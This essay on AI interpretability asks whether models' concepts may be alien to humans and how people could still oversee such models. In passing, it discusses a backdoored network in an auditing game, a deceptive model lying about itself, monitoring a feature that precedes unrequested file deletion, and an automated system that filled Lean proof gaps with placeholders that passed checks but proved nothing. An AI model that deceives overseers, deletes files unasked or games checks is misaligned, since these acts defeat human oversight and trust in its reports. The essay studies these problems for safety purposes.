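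Other researchers asked whether networks become less human-like as they improve. Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks in 2022 and found that the more accurate ones tended to rely less on the parts of a picture that people use to recognise an object. But when they trained networks to use those parts as well, the networks became more human-like and more accurate. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted vision models using human judgements of which object in a set of three was the odd one out. The adjusted models organised pictures more as people do and often coped better with unfamiliar data. So the trend that Fel and colleagues found seems to depend on how people train networks.

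### Finding what one looks for

Researchers who inspect models have mostly found familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues call this a "Fermi paradox", after Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. They suspect it results from how researchers search. To find out whether a model represents refusal, for example, researchers collect cases where it refuses and cases where it doesn't, and look for the difference. This method can't discover a concept that nobody has thought of.

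Searches that don't start from human labels can still be biased toward concepts people can name. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without being told what they should mean, but people are more likely to publish the ones they can name. The two Anthropic methods have a different bias, because the J-space is built from tokens in the model's vocabulary and the verbalizer writes English that it first learned from summaries. Neither method could show an alien concept plainly. The concept might appear as lost variance, a meaningless list of words, or a fluent but slightly wrong description.

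Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted a model's internal activity, as in the well-known example where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives something close to "queen". The verbalizer, which puts this activity into words, mostly named the expected answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. This may mean that it describes such combinations correctly, but a verbalizer that turned everything into the nearest familiar idea would produce the same result.

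If researchers are better at identifying familiar features than unfamiliar ones, their results could hide many unfamiliar features. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, half of them unfamiliar, and researchers identify 90 per cent of the familiar ones but only 5 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. They will report 450 familiar features and 25 unfamiliar ones, so about 95 per cent of the features they report will be familiar. If only 50 of the 1,000 were unfamiliar, the figure would be above 99 per cent. The two percentages are similar, although the first model has ten times as many unfamiliar features as the second.

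The charge of bias is therefore fair, and we can't use the familiar features in the literature to estimate what proportion of all features are familiar. But this bias isn't evidence that unfamiliar features exist. As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, there is also good reason to expect a lot of overlap between language models' concepts and ours, because these models learn mainly from human writing. A model that predicts what people will write next has to represent many of the things people write about.

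Researchers can also begin a search with the model instead of with human ideas. Those who studied AlphaZero, which learned without human examples, began with the program's own choices and found unfamiliar concepts, at least some of which grandmasters seem to have learned. Pierucci and colleagues suggest searching other systems, such as models trained on signals from electronic noses, whose sensors divide up smells differently from human noses. They also cite experiments in which programs that had to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Human writing has less influence on which distinctions training favours in these systems, so finding only familiar concepts in them would be stronger evidence against alien ones.

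## What each view implies for interpreting more capable systems

Interpretability researchers hope to explain models to people, which is possible only if people can understand what the models have learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture called explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak form "load-bearing" for interpretability. They think that if it is false, the field can't achieve its goal, and many researchers should consider working on something else.

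They acknowledge that they offer no argument that either form is true. Both forms cover only systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which a proof would first have to define. The idea comes from universal computers. Just as one universal computer can run another's programs, some minds might be able to explain any other mind in the same class. One would need a measure of how complex an explanation is, and a reason to think that people and the machine belong to the same class. Otherwise, whenever a machine used a concept nobody could learn, a defender could say the machine belonged to a higher class.

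"Most" also needs a definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but experiments by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this can be a poor guide to what matters.

The weak form might be true and still not be enough for safety. Suppose engineers understand 99 per cent of what a model does when it runs a power grid, but the remaining 1 per cent governs what it does when two major lines fail at once. They couldn't predict what it would do in that emergency. The ambition to explain whole models depends on the weak form, but interpretability could be useful even if the weak form were false, because researchers might find and control a few important features in an otherwise incomprehensible model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that someone who wants to steer a model may need a less precise explanation than someone who wants a guarantee.

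### When the model is the teacher

If the universality thesis is true, interpretability becomes a problem of teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model teach a person about itself through a long conversation, in which it infers what she knows and what confuses her. It might set exercises slightly too hard for her to do alone, the kind the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought people learn most from. The paper's examples are hypothetical.

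Suppose a company's model forwards some customer complaints to a manager. An employee thinks it picks out the angry ones. The model shows her a furious complaint it didn't forward and a polite one it did. After more examples, she notices that the forwarded complaints all mention someone other than the customer, such as a child or a neighbour, who might get hurt. She then predicts which of 20 new complaints the model will forward, and a colleague compares her predictions with the model's choices.

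Kim and colleagues recommend scoring people on new cases this way. They warn that models often can't correctly explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can talk fluently without being able to explain the grammar. The model may therefore give the employee a wrong explanation, but if she relies on it, she will tend to predict wrongly and score low. When the lesson is about a feature inside the model, researchers can read the correct answers from the feature's activity instead of asking the model.

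The test has to be balanced. If the model sends on only 5 per cent of complaints, someone who always answers "no" will be right 95 per cent of the time, so half the test cases should be ones that it sends on. Even then, someone who is guessing has some chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right:

$$\frac{\binom{20}{15}+\binom{20}{16}+\dots+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021.$$

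This is fine for one feature, but if people took such a test on each of a million features without learning anything about them, they would still pass about 21,000.

Testing people is slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human students while researchers develop the lessons. But a language model, like the earlier version of AlphaZero that served as a student, might easily learn a distinction that no person could.

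### The price of a million lessons

Suppose a model has a million features and a person needs one hour to learn each. The hour is only a guess, and probably a low one for difficult concepts. Most people in the maze experiment practised for more than three hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the lessons would take

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 1}{2{,}000} = 500 \text{ working years}.$$

In a forty-year career, one person could learn 80,000 features, or 8 per cent of the total, if she never forgot any.

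Five hundred people could share the work and finish in a year, each learning 2,000 features. But a model's output usually depends on several features together, and for any two features, the chance that the same person had learned both would be only about one in 500. The team might therefore understand every feature while no single member understood how the model produces an output. Colleagues could teach each other, but that would require more lessons.

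One could reply that people need to learn only the features that matter for safety. They would not need to understand how a model chooses between "big" and "large", for example, before trusting it with hospital records. If only 1,000 of the million features mattered, one person could learn them in six months.

But someone has to find those 1,000 features first. Researchers could strengthen each feature artificially and check whether the model starts to lie, say, or to break into other computers. Suppose this test catches 95 per cent of the features that matter and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag

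$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 999{,}000 = 10{,}940$$

features. Learning them all would take about five and a half working years, which a small team could manage.

The test would also miss 50 features that matter, probably not at random. It would tend to miss features with harmful effects that nobody thought to look for, and features that do harm only in combination. Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety tests rely on categories people can specify in advance, such as deception or power seeking, while the distinctions that drive a model's behaviour may not match those categories. Researchers would already have to know a good deal about what a feature does to be confident that it doesn't matter for safety.

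### Labels for closed concepts

If a machine concept is closed to humans, people cannot learn it, but researchers can still name it. Suppose a model that runs a factory has a feature that is usually active when a machine overheats, so researchers label it "overheating". The feature actually tracks a property of the whole factory that no person can grasp and that usually goes along with heat. An engineer who reads the label will expect cooling the machine to solve the problem and a low value to mean that nothing is too hot, but both expectations may be wrong.

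When a researcher finds exceptions to a feature's label, she can study them until she finds a better label, provided humans can learn the concept. If they can't, every label will fail somewhere, and she may dismiss the exceptions as mistakes by the model. A bare number, such as "feature 48,213", would mislead her less. Researchers could also publish, next to each label, how often people who rely on it correctly predict the feature's activity in new cases.

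### Using a feature without knowing what it means

Engineers can still make some use of a feature that nobody understands. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a feature once they can find it again, measure when it is active, and change it with predictable results. Similarly, anaesthetists know which doses of their drugs work and what to watch for, though scientists still don't fully understand how the drugs remove consciousness.

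Suppose engineers notice that feature 48,213 rises shortly before an AI agent deletes files without being asked. They could pause the agent whenever the feature passes a certain level, or suppress the feature. But Pierucci and colleagues warn that setting a feature to zero doesn't necessarily remove it. Similarly, zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, not an absence of temperature. If the feature normally stays around 5, zero may be an extreme value that the network has never processed, and setting it there may cause the agent to do more harm than deleting files.

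Suppose the engineers use the alarm instead, and it catches the unwanted deletion in all of 3,000 independent trials. If the alarm missed one deletion in a thousand, the chance of such a perfect record would be

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, but only in situations like the ones they tried. If they move the agent from an office to a hospital, the agent might delete files for a different reason, without any rise in feature 48,213. Someone who knew what the feature tracked could judge whether the hospital differed in a way that mattered, but these engineers would have to run new trials. They would probably also have to repeat the trials after retraining the model, because training can change what a feature does.

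### Asking another AI for a summary

People could also ask a second AI to study the model and report in plain language. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each teaching conversation with a written summary that people can discuss and correct.

When a second AI summarizes how a model works, a human reader can test some of the summary. If the second AI reports that a travel model always books the cheaper of two flights arriving on the same day, she can give the model pairs of flights and check which it books. But she can't directly check a claim about a concept she doesn't have. If the model's choice depends on a closed concept, one that humans can't learn, the second AI can only describe it by comparing it to something she knows, and she can't tell how good the comparison is beyond the cases she tries. She also won't notice if the summary leaves something out. Asking a third AI helps only if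 it makes different mistakes from the second, and two AIs that learned from the same texts may well make the same ones.

To measure how reliable the second AI is, researchers could adapt the "auditing game" described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another uses interpretability tools to look for the alteration, without seeing the network's mistakes. If the second AI took the auditor's place, researchers could count how often it found the alteration. But a person thought of each alteration and can describe it, so the AI could do very well at this game and still be unable to convey a concept that no person has.

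The second AI might also lie, and so might a model that describes itself. Kim and colleagues accept that their conversational method may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model. But they suggest altering a model's internal activity during the conversation and asking it to explain the effects. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers can see. This might expose a lie, but it wouldn't help the researchers understand a closed concept.

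### Checking a proof without understanding it

In mathematics, people can sometimes check a claim completely without understanding how anyone arrived at it. It takes a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer in a minute. Similarly, a computer can check a proof that was very hard to find if it is written in a formal language such as Lean.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model unavailable to the public. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent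 of the main results have a formal version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others.

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and assumptions, even if nobody understands the proof or trusts the person or machine that wrote it.

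People do have to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Quartz (2026) reported that ten earlier proofs, which OpenAI published in August, contained no "sorry". But a missing argument can take other forms. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two attempts to formalise a result that an OpenAI model produced in May, which disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In one attempt, an automated system needed mathematics that was missing from Lean's library, so it filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. In the other, a team completed a formal version by assuming the two deepest results that the proof needed, and anyone who reads their theorem can see those assumptions.

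People also have to understand the statement of the theorem. "Every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. Someone skimming a long list of verified theorems might mistake it for a discovery about primes. Lean can't check whether a theorem means what the reader thinks it means, or whether it matters.

People can have a valid proof without understanding why the theorem is true. Park notes that nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the day the Erdős result was announced, in which they checked the argument and put it into terms that others in the field could use. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI said people would also need time to understand the October results. The ideas in these proofs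 may be new to most mathematicians, but nobody has given a reason to think that any of them is cognitively closed to humans.

### Why "this system is safe" isn't a theorem

If a computer can check a proof that nobody understands, perhaps an AI could prove that another AI is safe. Engineers can already prove some useful things about programs, for example that the program controlling a hospital pump never orders more than 10 milligrams of a drug per hour. But 2 milligrams might kill a child, and another patient might die if the pump delivers nothing. The pump might also deliver more than the program orders.

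The engineers could add a condition for each of these dangers, and for any new ones people thought of. But to prove that the pump will never harm anyone, they would need a definition of harm and a formal description of the patients, the drugs, the nurses and everything else relevant. They would also need evidence that the description is accurate, which no proof checker can provide. The task is much harder for a system that writes emails, runs programs and gives advice on any subject, because it can do harm in many more ways.

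Park wants AI systems that do important reasoning to state their crucial claims in a form that a computer can check. That would help where people can say exactly what they want. Park concedes that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Closed concepts would make this problem worse. Engineers might prove that feature 48,213 never rises above a certain level, but if nobody knows what the feature tracks, they can't tell how relevant the proof is to safety.

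### Olah's forecast

How often people will need these fallbacks depends partly on how models' concepts change as models improve. Hubinger describes a forecast by Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, but stresses that the post gives his own interpretation of Olah's views. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand. Larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use confused ones instead, but concepts become clearer as models improve further. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image network. He expected the trend to continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but would become "quite alien".

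No one seems to have tested this forecast directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Researchers have since found many features they can understand in far more capable language models, as Olah would expect, but they mostly look for familiar features and publish the ones they can name. Fel and colleagues found a trend away from human-like features in image networks. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because the trend seems to depend on training and people can understand features they don't use themselves.

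AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts give some support to the second half of the forecast, though some of them proved learnable. In mathematics, a model can prove something new using ideas that people already have. Scientific American reported that the key step in one result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. That description applies to the written proof, and the model's internal features may be less familiar. It is also hard to tell when a model passes human level, because it may be better than any person at one subject and worse than most at another.

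Whether a feature looks alien depends on what the researcher has studied. Park describes a small network that learned to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network wasn't given a method, and researchers found that it had learned to turn the numbers into rotations around a circle, using a branch of mathematics called Fourier analysis. They could work this out because they already knew Fourier analysis, while someone who didn't might have called the same features crisp but alien. Future researchers who find alien-looking features may only need to learn more mathematics to understand them.

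Hubinger doubts that interpretability has to get worse once models pass human level. He thinks Olah expected a decline only because Olah assumed an unaided human overseer, and that an "amplified" overseer, who has AI help, might continue to understand stronger models. If her AI helpers teach her the models' concepts, she will have to spend time and effort learning them. If they only report their conclusions, she won't be able to check everything they tell her.

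### Instructions in concepts that don't fit

Even a perfectly obedient system might be hard to instruct. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a superintelligent AI, one as far above us in intelligence as we are above ants. It would have options that no human could have thought of, and our concepts would fit them badly. He can't give an example of such an option, for the same reason that McGinn can't give a clear example of a closed concept, so he imagines humans who faithfully serve ants.

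In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they breed anteaters and release them next to the ants. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain an anteater farm to them afterwards. In another, the humans are allowed to do only things that ants would recognise. When a deadly fungus spreads, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die out. In a third, they are allowed to do anything except change the ants' way of life, so they fill other planets with laboratories to protect a single species.

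In the last story, a council of humans tries to determine what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides to put some ants on spaceships travelling near the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop rapidly. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what the ants would want, since ants who could understand the question would be very different from real ones.

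The antifungal story has the clearest lesson for interpretability. If we let an AI carry out only plans that its human overseers understand, we would rule out the equivalent of anteater farms, but also the equivalent of the antifungal. If the universality thesis is true, the overseers could eventually learn enough to approve the drug, but the colonies might be dead by then. We could instead judge the AI by results and let it do whatever keeps people healthy, but the humans with the anteater farms were also pursuing a result that had once seemed good for the ants.

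Conitzer considers the reply that AI may not get very much further than us. A talented person might almost reach its understanding of any one topic after a lifetime of study, or a few generations might reach it together, so people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He doesn't see how we could be confident of this, and he mentions as evidence against it that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But this suggests psychological closure at most, which needn't stop a physicist from telling a machine what kind of quantum device she wants.

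The comparison with ants has the same weakness as McGinn's comparison with monkeys, since ants have no language or writing. But Conitzer claims to show only that many current ideas about controlling AI wouldn't work well if AI were as far above us as we are above ants, not that it will be.

### When learning takes too long

Suppose an engineer has thirty days to decide whether a model should run a city's water supply, but the model's decisions depend on a concept that nobody has learned yet and that would take three years to learn. When she has to decide, she won't be able to predict what the model will do if a pump fails during a flood, and her position would be the same if the concept were closed, meaning that humans could never learn it. In either case, she can reject the model, limit it to reversible actions, set alarms on its features, or trust another AI's report.

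If $T$ is the time needed to learn a concept and $D$ is the time until the decision, the engineer will lack the concept when she needs it whenever

$$T > D.$$

For a closed concept, $T$ is infinite, but for her purposes anything over thirty days is just as bad. She probably can't tell whether a concept is closed or just slow to learn, because a student who is close to learning something can look much like one who never will. So even if the universality thesis is true, she needs a plan for using, or refusing to use, a model she doesn't understand.

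The difference between a concept that is slow to learn and one that humans cannot learn matters more to whoever pays for the training. If the concept is only slow to learn and later models still use it, a student who starts now could be overseeing the city's water in three years, or perhaps in one with a better course. If humans cannot learn the concept, the money is wasted. Money spent teaching a learnable concept may also be wasted if the city replaces its model every year and each new one relies on different concepts, because the city would have replaced the model before anyone finished the course on it.
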